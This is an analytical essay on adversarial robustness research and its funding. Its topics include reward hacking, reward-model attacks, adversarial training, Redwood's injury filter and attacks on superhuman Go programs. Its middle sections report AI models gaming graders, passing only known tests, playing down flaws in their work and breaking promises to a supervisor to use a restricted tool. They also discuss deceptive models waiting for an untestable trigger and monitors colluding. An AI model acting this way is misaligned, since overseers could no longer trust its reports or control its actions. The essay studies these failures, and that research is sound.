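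Companies have the same problem with the models they sell. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the models' growing habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins to a reward signal meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, the signal tended to score answers with those words above answers to the same problem without them. The personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. The habit grew even when the personality was switched off, and some of the text with those words ended up in later training data. OpenAI had started training GPT-5.5 before it found the cause, and that model had the habit too.

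### Models that aim to please the grader

These failures are embarrassing but not dangerous in themselves. A company has strong commercial reasons to fix a model that answers maths questions with "Solution", so it doesn't need a safety grant to do it. The argument from misalignment is much stronger if models learn a general tendency to pursue whatever gets rewarded. According to Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, misalignment in practice increasingly involves motivations of this kind, with current systems writing code that passes only the known tests and playing down problems in their work.

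*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, presents a way to measure reward-seeking. The tendency is hard to observe directly, because a model that aims for a high score and one that aims to do what its developers intend behave identically whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. The researchers therefore trained two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents, such as news articles and academic papers. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing tasks at all costs while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other learned the reverse.

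Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that it needed to finish its task. The researchers tested an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3 from a training run aimed at capabilities, before any safety training. The late version broke its promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task, and 9% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. The early version did so 40% and 24% of the time, respectively. The late version had also broken the promise close to 87% of the time before it saw any documents, so the documents about task completion didn't create the misbehaviour.

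Whether this is a failure of robustness depends on what the grader got wrong. A grader has a robustness problem if it misapplies the right criterion to unusual inputs, as when Zhao's judge accepted "Solution" as a correct answer. It has a specification problem if it reliably applies the wrong criterion. The goblins probably involved some of each, since a creature metaphor really is playful, and nobody had specified how much playfulness was too much. The grader in the invented documents has a specification problem, because it reliably rewards something that OpenAI's leadership doesn't want.

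The model's readiness to follow the grader is a further problem that better grading might not solve. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark and colleagues point out that even a model trained with a perfect grader could behave badly where nobody is grading it. Training might not remove this tendency, because a model that correctly predicts the grader's preferences gets the same reward as one that shares the developer's aims.

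Robust graders could still make the tendency less likely to develop. The researchers also tested gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, before and after Redwood Research had trained it to cheat on tests for reward. Changing what the model believed the grader wanted shifted its coding style by an average of 33 percentage points before that training and 86 points after. A second model trained to cheat, based on Kimi K2.5, changed far less. Højmark and colleagues also cite earlier findings that training on blatant reward hacking makes models misbehave on unrelated prompts. If successful cheating during training has such effects, making graders harder to cheat should prevent some of them. This inference is plausible, but the experiment didn't compare models trained with robust and ordinary graders.

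### Worst-case training against rare catastrophes

An older argument for robustness is that a system might behave badly on rare occasions even if its training signal was good. In the 2022 AXRP podcast interview *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*, Ziegler credits Paul Christiano with dividing alignment into the problems of giving a system good feedback and avoiding catastrophic failures. Christiano's *Low stakes alignment* sets the second problem aside by assuming that no single decision matters much. Developers can then correct bad behaviour by collecting more data and retraining, and average-case performance is good enough. But if one action could do irreversible harm, they need to prevent it the first time.

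Ordinary testing gives surprisingly little assurance about that. In 2019 Evan Hubinger worked through a simple case in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*. A model has behaved acceptably on all of $n$ training steps and will take $m$ steps in use. If every step carries the same unknown risk, and all levels of risk seemed equally likely beforehand, then

$$P(\text{at least one unacceptable act in use})=\frac{m}{n+m+1}$$

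If all failure rates are considered equally likely before training, a model that completes a million training steps without failing has about a 50% chance of failing at least once in the next million steps, and a 99.9% chance in the next billion. Reducing the risk to 1% would take about 99 failure-free training steps for every step in use. The starting assumption is pessimistic for a well-designed system, but the calculation is optimistic because it assumes the model can't tell training from use.

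Christiano's proposed remedy was adversarial training, in which a second system, the adversary, searches for unacceptable behaviour. Honest mistakes count as acceptable, so the model needn't be perfect. But a deceptive model might behave acceptably until it sees a signal that no adversary can produce. Christiano's example is the factorization of RSA-2048, a large number that is the product of two unknown primes. A model could easily check a published factorization by multiplying, but the adversary can't find the factors to include in a test.

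The relaxed version lets the adversary describe a situation without constructing it, for example "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048". An overseer then estimates how likely the situation is to arise and how likely the model is to misbehave if it does. If these estimates were 10% and 90%, the estimated risk would be 9%. The adversary looks for the description with the highest estimated risk, and training tries to reduce that risk. For the second estimate, the overseer would need tools that show what the model would do in a situation nobody can create. A deceptive model might fool those tools, so worst-case training also depends on a robust helper.

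Redwood Research tried and failed to stop a system from ever describing injuries, partly as practice for this problem. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (2022), people used a software tool to search for harmful text that a filter wrongly let through, and the researchers retrained the filter on what they found. The filter's failures were much easier to stage than a deceptive model's would be, so the disappointing result is a bad sign for the harder task.

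### Whether alignment can do without robust helpers

Developers can partly avoid the problem by limiting how hard they optimise. In the maths example, a penalty of $\beta=0.5$ keeps odd answers below 2% but leaves 23.5% of answers poor, so the unreliable reward model still leads to worse answers. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) describes such penalties as pivotal in current methods but notes that reward hacking still occurs with them. A penalty that keeps a model close to its starting point also makes it harder to teach the model something really new, and it gives no protection if the original model was misaligned.

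*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin, 2026) tested robust reward models alongside the penalty. It treated the model in training as an attacker that adapts to the reward model's weaknesses. At both penalty strengths tested, models trained with the robust reward models drifted less from the original than models trained with the ordinary one. An AI judge preferred their answers in about 46% of comparisons and the other models' answers in 39–43%, with the rest ties. The two methods can work together, although the gain in quality was small and the judge could have weaknesses of its own.

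FAR.AI itself favored methods that tolerate vulnerable helpers over making helpers robust, because it thought robustness had already received a lot of research with only modest progress. A funder can therefore accept its argument that exploitable helpers are a problem for alignment and still fund a solution other than robustness.

People can also correct the reward model during training by regularly reviewing the main system's latest answers, noticing which flaws it exploits, and supplying new comparisons to fix them. The reward model then only has to be reliable on the answers the system currently gives, and poor robustness mainly means more human labour. This works well for blatant exploits. When a third of the answers are odd, someone who reads 20 of them is almost certain to see one. At the original rate of one in a thousand, they would have to read about 3,000 for a 95% chance.

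FAR.AI replies that the main system might find exploits faster than people can correct them, or learn to fool the people too. Fooling people is the more worrying possibility, because neither more labels from the same people nor a reward model that perfectly predicted their judgements would help. Human correction also relies on Christiano's low-stakes assumption, since reviewers can't undo an irreversible act by labelling it as bad.

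A more radical objection, listed as a criticism in the post Hendrycks co-wrote, is that two intelligent agents able to reason about each other will necessarily collude. A helper's resistance to trickery would then be irrelevant. "Necessarily" seems too strong, and a reward model that only produces scores is hardly an agent, but the worry is more serious for capable models that monitor or debate each other. The post also suggests that research on honesty and transparency would undercut collusion, so anyone convinced by the objection has a reason to fund that work before robustness.

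The last doubt is whether research on human attackers would improve helpers. According to the same post, little knowledge had passed between robustness research on images and on text. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar gap. TextFooler, a standard attack that swaps words for synonyms, fooled the paper's reward model on 18.8% of test prompts, and on none by a stricter measure. An attack that changes the style of the text failed completely. The researchers then trained a model to write answers that the target reward model scored highly and a second reward model scored poorly, and this succeeded on every test prompt. Some of the answers that fooled leading reward models had no punctuation or had random text in the middle.

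The attack stopped working after two rounds of adding about 1,000 such answers to the reward model's training data, marked as the worse choice. RLHF could then run for three times as many steps before reward hacking appeared. This is the best evidence that robustness work can help with alignment, but the attack was designed for reward models rather than borrowed from research on human attackers.

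Tamber and colleagues had more success with standard methods, partly because they searched much harder. Bukharin's team gave each of the older attacks 50 attempts per prompt, while Tamber's allowed up to about 131,000 variants of an answer. With that many variants, three ways of altering words or characters made the reward model score a bad answer above a good one 93–99% of the time. Training on a mixture of attacks cut the success rate of two of them to about 63–65%, but the third still worked 97% of the time. Defences against one kind of attack also often failed against other kinds, such as inserting an unrelated sentence.

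Search methods and adversarial training seem to carry over to alignment better than specific defences do. Some defences against misuse, such as identity checks and account bans, have no use inside a training run. A funder who cares mainly about misalignment would therefore do better to support testing reward models and monitors against a system trained to exploit them than jailbreak defences in general.

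## Whether robustness research is neglected or crowded

Adversarial robustness has one of the largest literatures of any topic in AI safety, so another grant or researcher might add little. But most of those papers are about image classifiers and similar systems, and far fewer are about the language-model safeguards and reward models that make robustness important for misuse and misalignment. Whether the field looks crowded therefore depends largely on which papers a funder counts.

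### Counting papers

Nicholas Carlini, who co-wrote *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, kept a well-known list meant to include every paper on adversarial examples. It had 13,697 entries when the updates stopped in September 2025, according to Waseda University's *New pages*. A research group at Waseda has continued the list using a program trained on Carlini's entries to identify relevant papers. By 1 September 2026, the program had found another 2,806 papers, about eight a day, bringing the total to roughly 16,500.

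The additions from August 2026 include attacks on malware detectors and chest X-ray software, and patterned clothing that hides the wearer from cameras. Of the 145 August papers that the program rated highest, about 30, or a fifth, have titles about jailbreaks, prompt injection or other ways of attacking or protecting the safety of language models and agents, the systems that worry safety funders most. If that share held all year, there would be about 600 such papers. The true number is probably higher, because a program trained on an older list may miss newer kinds of attack.

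Robustness also looked crowded compared with other safety topics a few years ago. In *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, a report for Georgetown University's research centre CSET, Toner and Acharya (2022) used citations to group papers. They found eight clusters relevant to the three areas, containing 15,197 papers. About 6,150 papers were in clusters on robustness, 5,000 on interpretability (understanding how models work inside) and 4,000 on teaching systems what people want. The largest cluster, with 4,406 papers, was almost entirely about adversarial examples. Toner and Acharya caution that the clusters include some irrelevant papers and miss many relevant ones, so the comparison is approximate.

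*Still a drop in the bucket*, from CSET's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), estimates that researchers published about 45,000 AI safety articles between 2018 and 2023, only about 2% of all AI research. In ETO's newer data, for 2019 to 2024, 11,829 articles had an American author, or 21% of the total, which implies roughly 56,000 articles overall. But ETO deliberately defines safety broadly, including work on explaining a model's decisions and on undesired bias as well as on adversarial inputs. An advocate could cite the 2% as evidence that safety is neglected and a sceptic could cite the 56,000 as evidence that it isn't, but neither figure is a good measure of how many people are trying to stop jailbreaks.

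These counts also go out of date quickly. Between 2019 and 2024, the number of safety articles published each year grew by 66% for American authors and 365% for Chinese authors. Someone who chooses a PhD topic because few researchers work on it may find it crowded by the time they graduate.

Finally, paper counts leave out work that companies don't publish. Semafor noted that OpenAI did not show up as a major contributor in an earlier Georgetown count, although the company has staff working on safety. Safeguards are probably underrepresented partly because publishing exactly how a filter works can help people get around it.

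### Counting people and public money

Far fewer people work on safeguards than the number of papers on adversarial examples would suggest. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) put the number at the equivalent of 100 or more full-time workers, who build classifiers, monitors and systems for responding quickly to new attacks. If an average paper on adversarial examples takes one person three months, which is a guess and probably a low one, the 2,806 recent papers represent about 700 person-years of work, most of it on other kinds of system. The two groups overlap, since people who work on safeguards also publish papers.

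The estimate of 100 or more people includes those working on prompt injection, which mostly threatens a model's users, as well as those working on catastrophic misuse. It doesn't include people who make reward models harder to exploit during training, so it is a poor guide to neglect for a funder concerned mainly with misalignment.

Much of the work on safeguards takes place inside AI companies, and some of the projects are large. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* lists a robustness team at OpenAI and an Anthropic paper with 43 authors on a system of filters called Constitutional Classifiers. Governments also employ some people in this area. In the talk *Safeguards in 2025+*, Davies described the AISI safeguards team's work on making closed models more secure. Security companies sell filters and attack testing to businesses that use AI, and paper counts miss most of that work.

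Public money has mostly funded work on different problems. In 2019 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, announced a programme called Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD). DARPA (2019) gave the example of an altered stop sign that a self-driving car's software read as a 45 mph speed limit. The agency wanted more general defences because existing ones protected only against specific attacks defined in advance. DefenseScoop (2024) reported that the Pentagon requested $10 million for GARD in fiscal 2024 and nothing for 2025, because the programme was ending. GARD's researchers had worked with Google on new algorithms and released their tools publicly.

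A later DARPA programme, SABER, tests AI systems in military equipment. DARPA points out that researchers have mostly demonstrated attacks in laboratories, with complete control of the data and access to the model's inner workings. The results therefore may not show how well the attacks would work in a military operation. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reports a SABER contract worth $3.9 million. Kitware (2026) announced another for $4 million over two years, which includes field tests. GovContractFinder's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2026) lists an award of $4.7 million. If these are separate contracts, they total about $12.6 million. Some of the methods might carry over to chatbots, but neither programme set out to stop language models from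 helping terrorists or to make reward models more reliable.

The US National Science Foundation (NSF) programme *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) was explicitly about safety. NSF planned to give $20 million to about 18 projects over two years, in partnership with Open Philanthropy and the related foundation Good Ventures. Open Philanthropy contributed $5 million, and NSF later announced $10.9 million in awards. In its call for proposals, NSF counted robustness and resilience to rare, extreme events as forms of safety, but specified that "research on securing learning-enabled systems against adversaries is not in scope".

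That rule would presumably have excluded adversarial robustness work such as a new defence against jailbreaks. It might have allowed robustness work that stopped a system from exploiting its reward model, because no outside attacker is involved and the call listed systems that competently pursue unintended objectives among the failures to prevent. ETO's definition of safety would include both kinds of work.

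NSF funds security separately through its *Security, Privacy, and Trust in Cyberspace (SaTC 2.0)* programme, so the exclusion doesn't show that the US government neglected the field. Bureauify's *Security Foundations of Safe Learning Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* records an NSF award of $594,777 to the University of Notre Dame for work on the security of physical systems, such as autonomous vehicles, that use safe reinforcement learning. The split could still leave a gap, because safety reviewers may have to turn away work on jailbreaks, while security reviewers have no particular reason to prefer work on attacks that could lead to a catastrophe.

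### A crowd in the wrong place

In 2022, Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside gave robustness one dot for neglectedness because many researchers were already working on it. They gave it two dots for tractability because it had problems ready to work on and research was progressing, if slowly. It got three for importance because they considered high reliability necessary for safe superintelligence. Anomaly detection, which is meant to identify unusual inputs or behaviour, got two dots for neglectedness. Its most cited paper had a little over 1,000 citations, while one robustness paper had more than 10,000.

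A low neglectedness rating doesn't by itself rule out funding robustness research. Hendrycks and Woodside gave transparency research, which includes work on understanding the insides of models, the same ratings for importance and neglectedness as robustness but only one dot for tractability. On those ratings, a funder should have preferred robustness. FAR.AI was less hopeful about tractability. Its 2023 *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* rated neglectedness low and tractability low to medium, and advised researchers to choose robustness projects selectively.

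Both assessments made exceptions for work closer to the dangers that concern safety funders. Hendrycks and Woodside considered work on large systems and well-resourced attackers neglected. FAR.AI added attacks that aren't limited to small changes, and research on language models or superhuman game-playing programs. It also wanted more work on adversarial training that aims only to prevent catastrophic mistakes, and on systems that detect an attack while in use and learn from it.

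The field may have plenty of researchers but too few working on the right problems. Part of the reason is the concentration on tiny changes to images, which *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* criticized. DARPA's *GARD* also describes current research as focused on changes too small for people to notice. A defence against those changes might do nothing to stop someone who rewords a question about biological weapons.

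There is a reasonable case for the research on images, though. An attacker can use gradients to search efficiently for changes to an image, whereas attacks on text are often cruder. Hendrycks and Woodside therefore saw images as a way to study powerful attackers before equally strong attacks on language models existed. Some of the methods, such as adversarial training, have since helped to protect reward models, but specific defences have transferred less well. A paper on images should therefore count for something, though probably much less than a paper on the system a funder wants to protect.

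The field has also changed since these assessments. Even 600 papers a year on language models and agents would be a substantial literature. Academics can now study capable open-weight models without paying to train them, so a lack of computing power is a smaller obstacle than it was in 2022. Large experiments are still expensive, and outsiders cannot fully test safeguards that a company keeps secret. A funder should look for specific gaps in current work on language models rather than assume the whole topic is neglected because most older papers were about images.

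### How boundaries create neglect

The choice of boundary can have an enormous effect on the calculation. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that research has logarithmic returns, so each doubling of the money spent on a problem does the same amount of good. If $x$ is yearly spending and $k$ combines the problem's importance and tractability, then the good done and the value of an extra dollar are

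$$V(x)=k\ln x,\qquad \frac{dV}{dx}=\frac{k}{x}$$

The value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to existing spending. If two problems have the same $k$, a dollar does 20 times as much good for one that receives $10 million a year as for one that receives $200 million. For a grant of $1 million, the ratio is about 19, because the grant makes the problem with less funding slightly less neglected.

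The calculation goes wrong if someone carves the $10 million problem out of the $200 million field and keeps the same $k$. Solving one part of a problem usually does less good than solving all of it. Suppose that the part accounts for a share $w$ of the field's importance and a share $s$ of its spending, and that the two are equally tractable. Compared with a dollar spread across the field in the existing proportions, a dollar for that part is worth

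$$\frac{wk/(sx)}{k/x}=\frac{w}{s}$$

times as much, where $k$ and $x$ now refer to the whole field. A narrower problem is therefore a better use of money only if its share of the importance is larger than its share of the spending. The table applies this to invented figures.

| Problem | Yearly spending | Apparent neglect | Share of importance | Value of an extra dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All adversarial robustness | $200 million | 1× | 100% | 1× |
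| Language-model safeguards and reward models | $40 million | 5× | 60% | 3× |
| Reward models only | $10 million | 20× | 25% | 5× |
| Reward models that overrate answers without punctuation | $0.5 million | 400× | 0.1% | 0.4× |

The last problem in the table looks by far the most neglected, but it is the worst investment there. Almost any project can be made to look neglected if its problem is defined narrowly enough. Overrating unpunctuated answers is a real flaw in a reward model, and Bukharin and colleagues found answers that exploited a similar one. But if only that flaw is fixed, a model trained with the reward model can still learn to exploit another.

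Narrower categories can still be better choices than the field as a whole. In the table, reward models are the best choice because they receive only 5% of the money but account for a quarter of the importance. This result depends heavily on their share of the importance, which nobody can measure. If that share were only 3%, an extra dollar would be worth 0.6 times as much there as in the field as a whole. Two people who agree on the number of papers and dollars can therefore disagree about neglect because one worries more about misalignment.

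The calculation also leaves out the benefit to reward models from research elsewhere in the field. Suppose that a dollar spent on the rest of the field does as much for reward models as ten cents spent on them directly. The $190 million spent elsewhere then adds the equivalent of $19 million, and reward models effectively receive $29 million. Their apparent neglect falls from 20 times to about 7, and the value of an extra dollar falls from 5 times to about 1.7. (A full calculation would also count the benefit of reward-model research to the rest of the field.) If image research transfers at anything like this rate, some of the effort in that crowded area is well placed.

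The assumption of logarithmic returns may overstate the value of the first few dollars in a small area. A team that can't afford to run a large model may learn very little about how to defend it, so doubling a tiny budget could achieve almost nothing if the team still can't run one. A very small field may therefore need one large grant more than several small ones.

A funder can avoid most of these mistakes by first choosing which systems, attackers and harms to focus on, then counting the people whose work would help. For misuse, the funder might count company safeguard teams in full and give image researchers much less weight. For reward models, the funder would count people who work on reward hacking, even if they never use the word "adversarial".

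### What companies will pay for

A funder also has to consider the work that companies will later do on robustness. FAR.AI observed in 2023 that people were mostly not losing large sums to attacks on AI. It expected that to change once much of the economy depended on vulnerable AI systems. Robustness research might then attract as much money as all of information security, or even rival national defence budgets. AI could also make the research cheaper by doing part of it. If FAR.AI is right, a grant today might only bring forward progress that companies would eventually have paid for.

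Timing matters a great deal for misalignment, because developers need reliable reward models and monitors while they are training powerful systems. Funding that arrives after those systems have transformed the economy could be too late. FAR.AI gave a 45% chance that researchers would solve robustness only after AI had transformed the world, more than twice its estimate for solving it before then. Solving it even a few years sooner could therefore be very valuable.

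Companies probably need the least encouragement to work on prompt injection, because it harms their own customers, who may stop paying. Customers can also demand proof that the product is secure before they buy it. Some questions may still be neglected, such as how to protect people who use small developers' cheap products, but a safety funder should ask why the companies selling AI agents aren't already paying for the work.

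Companies have a weaker incentive to prevent a catastrophe, because most of the victims would not be customers and the company could not pay for all the damage. Suppose a company is worth $200 billion, and missing safeguards create a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of an attack that does $2 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $2 billion a year, but the owners can lose at most the value of the company, so their expected loss is no more than $200 million a year. A defence that removed the risk for $500 million a year would save society four times its cost, but it would save the owners at most $200 million a year.

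Stronger safeguards can also make a product worse. One criticism Hendrycks and Woodside listed of the robustness methods available in 2022 was that they greatly reduced general capabilities. A company sees slower responses or mistaken refusals every day, but it can hardly see the benefit of preventing a rare catastrophe. If a competitor offers a model that refuses less, customers may not notice that it is also easier to misuse.

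Companies may still act despite these incentives, because many employees care about preventing catastrophes and companies have promised safeguards in published policies. Governments can also require safeguards before a release, which works even when the company could never pay for the damage afterward. But a company may largely judge for itself whether it has met the standard in its own policy. Outside researchers can make that standard harder to meet with weak defences by developing better tests.

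Companies have mixed commercial incentives to fix flaws in reward models. OpenAI had good reason to trace and fix its models' habit of mentioning goblins, because customers could see it. But if a reward model overrates confident or flattering answers and customers enjoy those answers, the company might never discover the flaw, or might make more money because of it. Philanthropic money is likely to add more if it pays people to look for errors that ordinary product testing and customer complaints wouldn't reveal.

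Companies also have limited reason to pay for knowledge that mostly helps others. A new filter can give its developer an advantage, but a public method for comparing safeguards benefits every competitor and might show that the developer's own product is weak. Independent testing has a similar problem, because the company that hires people to attack its model also decides how long they work, what access they get and whether anyone sees the results. Grants could pay for testers who don't need the company's next contract, although the company would still have to give them enough access to test the safeguards properly.

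## What a decade of academic defences achieved

Independent testing matters in this field because researchers have often badly overrated their own defences. Researchers have repeatedly published defences with impressive results, only for others to design attacks tailored to them that brought their accuracy close to zero. A few methods have held up, and results on the best-studied problem have improved a good deal. A funder could still reasonably take the failures as a sign that robustness isn't tractable, so it matters why those defences failed.

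### Defences and the attacks that broke them

Many of the failed defences made the attacker's search harder without removing the inputs the attacker was looking for. Suppose a classifier rounds every pixel's brightness to the nearest tenth before it processes an image. A tiny change to one pixel usually disappears in the rounding, so the gradient is zero and an attack that follows the gradient finds nothing. But a change of 0.03 per pixel would still push roughly 30% of pixels over a rounding boundary, which may be enough to change the classifier's answer.

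An attacker who knows about the rounding can replace it with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient, then try the resulting image on the real classifier. If a defence relies on randomness, the attacker can average the gradient over many runs. Researchers call an attack built around a particular defence an adaptive attack. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) write in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* that a few principles like these were enough to break most defences. They cite several studies, the latest from 2020, in which adaptive attacks together got past more than 50 defences from leading machine learning conferences. Often the attack methods already existed when the defence came out.

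Simple checks can expose some of these mistakes. An attack should do better with more computing power. An attacker who may change the image without limit should defeat every classifier, because they can replace a photograph of a cat with one of a dog. If a defence appears to survive that, the attack isn't working properly.

The public leaderboard RobustBench tests defended image classifiers with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. Four of the published defences it lists are less than 2% accurate under these attacks. One of them classifies 91.03% of ordinary images correctly and 0.00% of attacked ones. The list probably makes the field look better than it is, because leaderboards of this kind exclude designs that are hard to test, such as those that depend on randomness.

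Even AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, can overestimate a defence's robustness. MeanSparse, a 2024 method, has a robust accuracy of 75.28% under AutoAttack, which would be the record, but an attack adapted to it lowers this to 73.10%, in second place. Another network drops from 71.28% to 64.20%.

Adversarial training is the main exception to this cycle. Mądry and colleagues reported that their colour-photograph network was 45.8% accurate under attack, and it is still 44.04% accurate under RobustBench's stronger attacks. Nearly all progress since then has come from improving their method.

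### The record on small photographs

RobustBench's most popular test uses CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny colour photographs in ten classes, such as cats and trucks. The attacker may change each colour value by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255, about 3% of the range. The table shows the best result published by the end of each year in which the record improved. The last column gives the share of correctly classified photographs that the attacker can still turn into errors.

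| Year | Accuracy under attack | Accuracy on ordinary images | Correct answers the attacker can flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 44.04% | 87.14% | 49% |
| 2019 | 59.53% | 89.69% | 34% |
| 2020 | 65.87% | 91.10% | 28% |
| 2021 | 66.56% | 92.23% | 28% |
| 2023 | 71.07% | 93.27% | 24% |
| 2024 | 73.71% | 93.68% | 21% |

An ordinary network on the same leaderboard gets 94.78% of unaltered images right and none of the attacked ones. So the progress is real, but it has slowed, with the record rising by 22 points between 2018 and 2020 and by only 8 in the next four years. The 2024 network, by Bartoldson and colleagues, still ranked first in June 2026, according to *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026).

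The later gains also took far more resources. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, and the record network trained on an extra 300 million synthetic ones. Better methods and data helped even without larger networks. On one widely used network design, the best score rose from 59.53% in 2019 to 67.73% in 2024.

A security engineer would find 73.71% less reassuring than it sounds. The test finds the worst change to each photograph but averages the results over photographs, and a real attacker may be able to choose the photograph as well. An attacker who can flip 21% of correct answers has about a 70% chance of at least one success with five randomly chosen photographs, and 91% with ten. The attacker may also go beyond 8 steps. Schwinn and colleagues point out that defences against small pixel changes can fail against colour shifts, weather or a printed patch.

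Six years of work roughly halved the attacker's chance of success on a problem much simpler than any that safety funders care about, which is slow but real progress.

### What robustness costs

A robustness tax is the ordinary performance that a developer gives up for better performance under attack. Papers on defences rarely report it clearly, because they leave out how well an undefended model would do. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) adds that comparison for 186 robust image classifiers.

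On CIFAR-10, with the 8-step limit, robust models were on average 12.0 percentage points less accurate than the best ordinary model, which reached 99.5%. Part of that gap came from the ordinary model's better design. Compared with ordinary networks of the same design, robust models were on average 7.9 points less accurate. That gap was 14.0 points on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, and 8.5 on ImageNet, which has larger photographs and where the attacker's limit was only 4 steps.

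These averages include many old models. The current record holder is 5.8 points behind the best ordinary model and only 1.1 behind the ordinary network on RobustBench. Whether that is worth paying depends on how often attacks happen. Let $a$ be the share of inputs that come from attackers, and assume that attackers always fool the ordinary model. The robust model then makes fewer mistakes overall if

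$$93.68(1-a)+73.71a>99.50(1-a),\qquad\text{so}\qquad a>\frac{5.82}{5.82+73.71}\approx 7.3\%$$

Few products face that many attacks. But if a successful attack does 100 times as much damage as an ordinary mistake, the threshold falls to about 0.08%. That could easily justify the tax for a malware filter, but not for an app that sorts holiday photographs.

Defences with guarantees lose much more accuracy on ordinary images than defences without them. For some networks, researchers can prove that no change within the limit will alter the answer. RobustBench lists one network with a proven accuracy of 32.24%. The strongest attacks reduce its accuracy to 32.64%, so the proof captures nearly all of its actual robustness. But the network gets only 44.73% of ordinary images right, so hardly anyone would want to use it.

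### Redwood Research's injury filter

Image benchmarks are weak evidence of whether adversarial training could prevent rare, disastrous failures in a language model. Redwood Research tested this more directly in a project it published in 2022, using fictional injuries as a stand-in for catastrophes. Its system was given three sentences of a story and had to write a fourth in which no one was injured. One language model proposed sentences, and a second, much smaller one filtered them by scoring how likely each was to contain an injury.

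The team first trained the filter on 166,210 human-labelled passages, mostly from fan fiction. It then ran three rounds of adversarial training. In the first, contractors wrote 1,492 passages meant to get injuries past the filter, though some contained none. In the second, GPT-3 paraphrased such passages to produce another 12,514. For the third, the team built a tool that highlighted the words that most influenced the filter's score and suggested replacements that would lower it. Contractors used the tool to produce 4,904 more passages.

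*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* reports how long contractors needed, on average, to find a new failure before and after all this.

| | Original filter | After adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| With the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |

Making the system more robust reduced its usefulness only slightly. The strict filter rejected about a quarter of harmless sentences, but the system could generate another, and people rated the accepted sentences about as good as unfiltered ones. A chatbot that refused a quarter of harmless questions would be far more annoying, so this result may not carry over to other products.

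Still, doubling the time it takes to find a failure is a modest return. At 13 minutes each, the 4,904 tool-assisted examples alone would have taken over 1,000 hours to write, and afterwards a contractor needed only 13 more minutes to find a failure. The extra time might deter a casual attacker, but not one who wants to cause a catastrophe.

Ordinary testing couldn't detect even that improvement. The original and final filters each missed two of the 2,447 injuries in a random sample.

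The team soon concluded that it had made the results sound too good. In *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project*, Daniel Ziegler, the paper's lead author (posting as dmz, 2022), wrote that the team "fell well short" of its original aim, a system that never produced an injury as far as anyone could tell. Random sampling still turned up failures, and adversarial training hadn't made them rarer. In about 40 minutes, a team member got the filter to accept a sentence in which a character's eyes explode and he dies, which it scored as having a 0.10% chance of containing an injury.

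Ziegler mostly blamed how the team had run the project. They had asked contractors to get the lowest possible score from the filter, so the contractors wrote borderline cases, such as a vague reference to an injury the day before, and the filter was trained on few blatant ones. It may also have learned to recognise the style of the contractors' examples rather than injuries in general. The team rarely retrained it while collecting data, so contractors could keep reusing a trick that worked. The filter was also too small to learn much from their examples.

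A larger model might have done better but would not necessarily have been robust. One commenter, Quintin Pope, found that GPT-3 recognised the exploding eyes as an injury when asked to reason step by step. Nate Thomas of Redwood replied that the attack had targeted a different model, and that the relevant question was how easily the same tools could find failures in GPT-3.

Ziegler concluded that a team that makes lots of mistakes won't easily achieve robustness in a difficult setting, and that the project provided little evidence about what a better-run one could do. That seems fair. The result should lower a funder's estimate of tractability somewhat, but a single attempt with a small model and avoidable errors can't show that the approach is hopeless.

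### Superhuman Go programs

The evidence from the board game Go is harder to attribute to weak models or poor execution. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, plays far better than any human. Its opponents can only place stones or pass, and the aim of the game is to beat an opponent, so playing well should be nearly the same as being hard to exploit.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program solely to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. The program could query KataGo's network but had no access to the weights. The first version learned to trick KataGo into ending the game too early. After training with 0.13% as much computation as KataGo, it won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without looking ahead. The researchers blocked that trick with a simple rule and trained again.

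The second attacker exploits a deeper weakness. It lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones, which KataGo fails to protect in time. FAR.AI cited this attacker for winning 97% of games against a superhuman KataGo. It still won 72% when KataGo searched ten million positions before each move. Amateurs can beat the attacker, but human experts can copy its strategy and consistently defeat several superhuman programs.

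KataGo's developer responded with adversarial training, adding positions based on the attack to a small fraction of practice games. The new version never lost to the original attacker. Tseng, McLean and colleagues then retrained the attacker against the new version, using 8% as much computation as the defence had used, and the retrained attacker won 92% of its games (*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, 2024).

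Tseng and colleagues also tried two defences of their own. In the first, an attacker and a defender took turns training for nine rounds. The second replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer, in case the older design caused the weakness. The table gives the results against attackers trained to beat each defence. A Go program gets stronger when it searches more positions per move, and KataGo needs about 64 positions per move to be superhuman.

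| Defence | New attacker | Positions searched per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added positions, December 2023 | Offers a trap that doesn't use rings | 512 | 91% |
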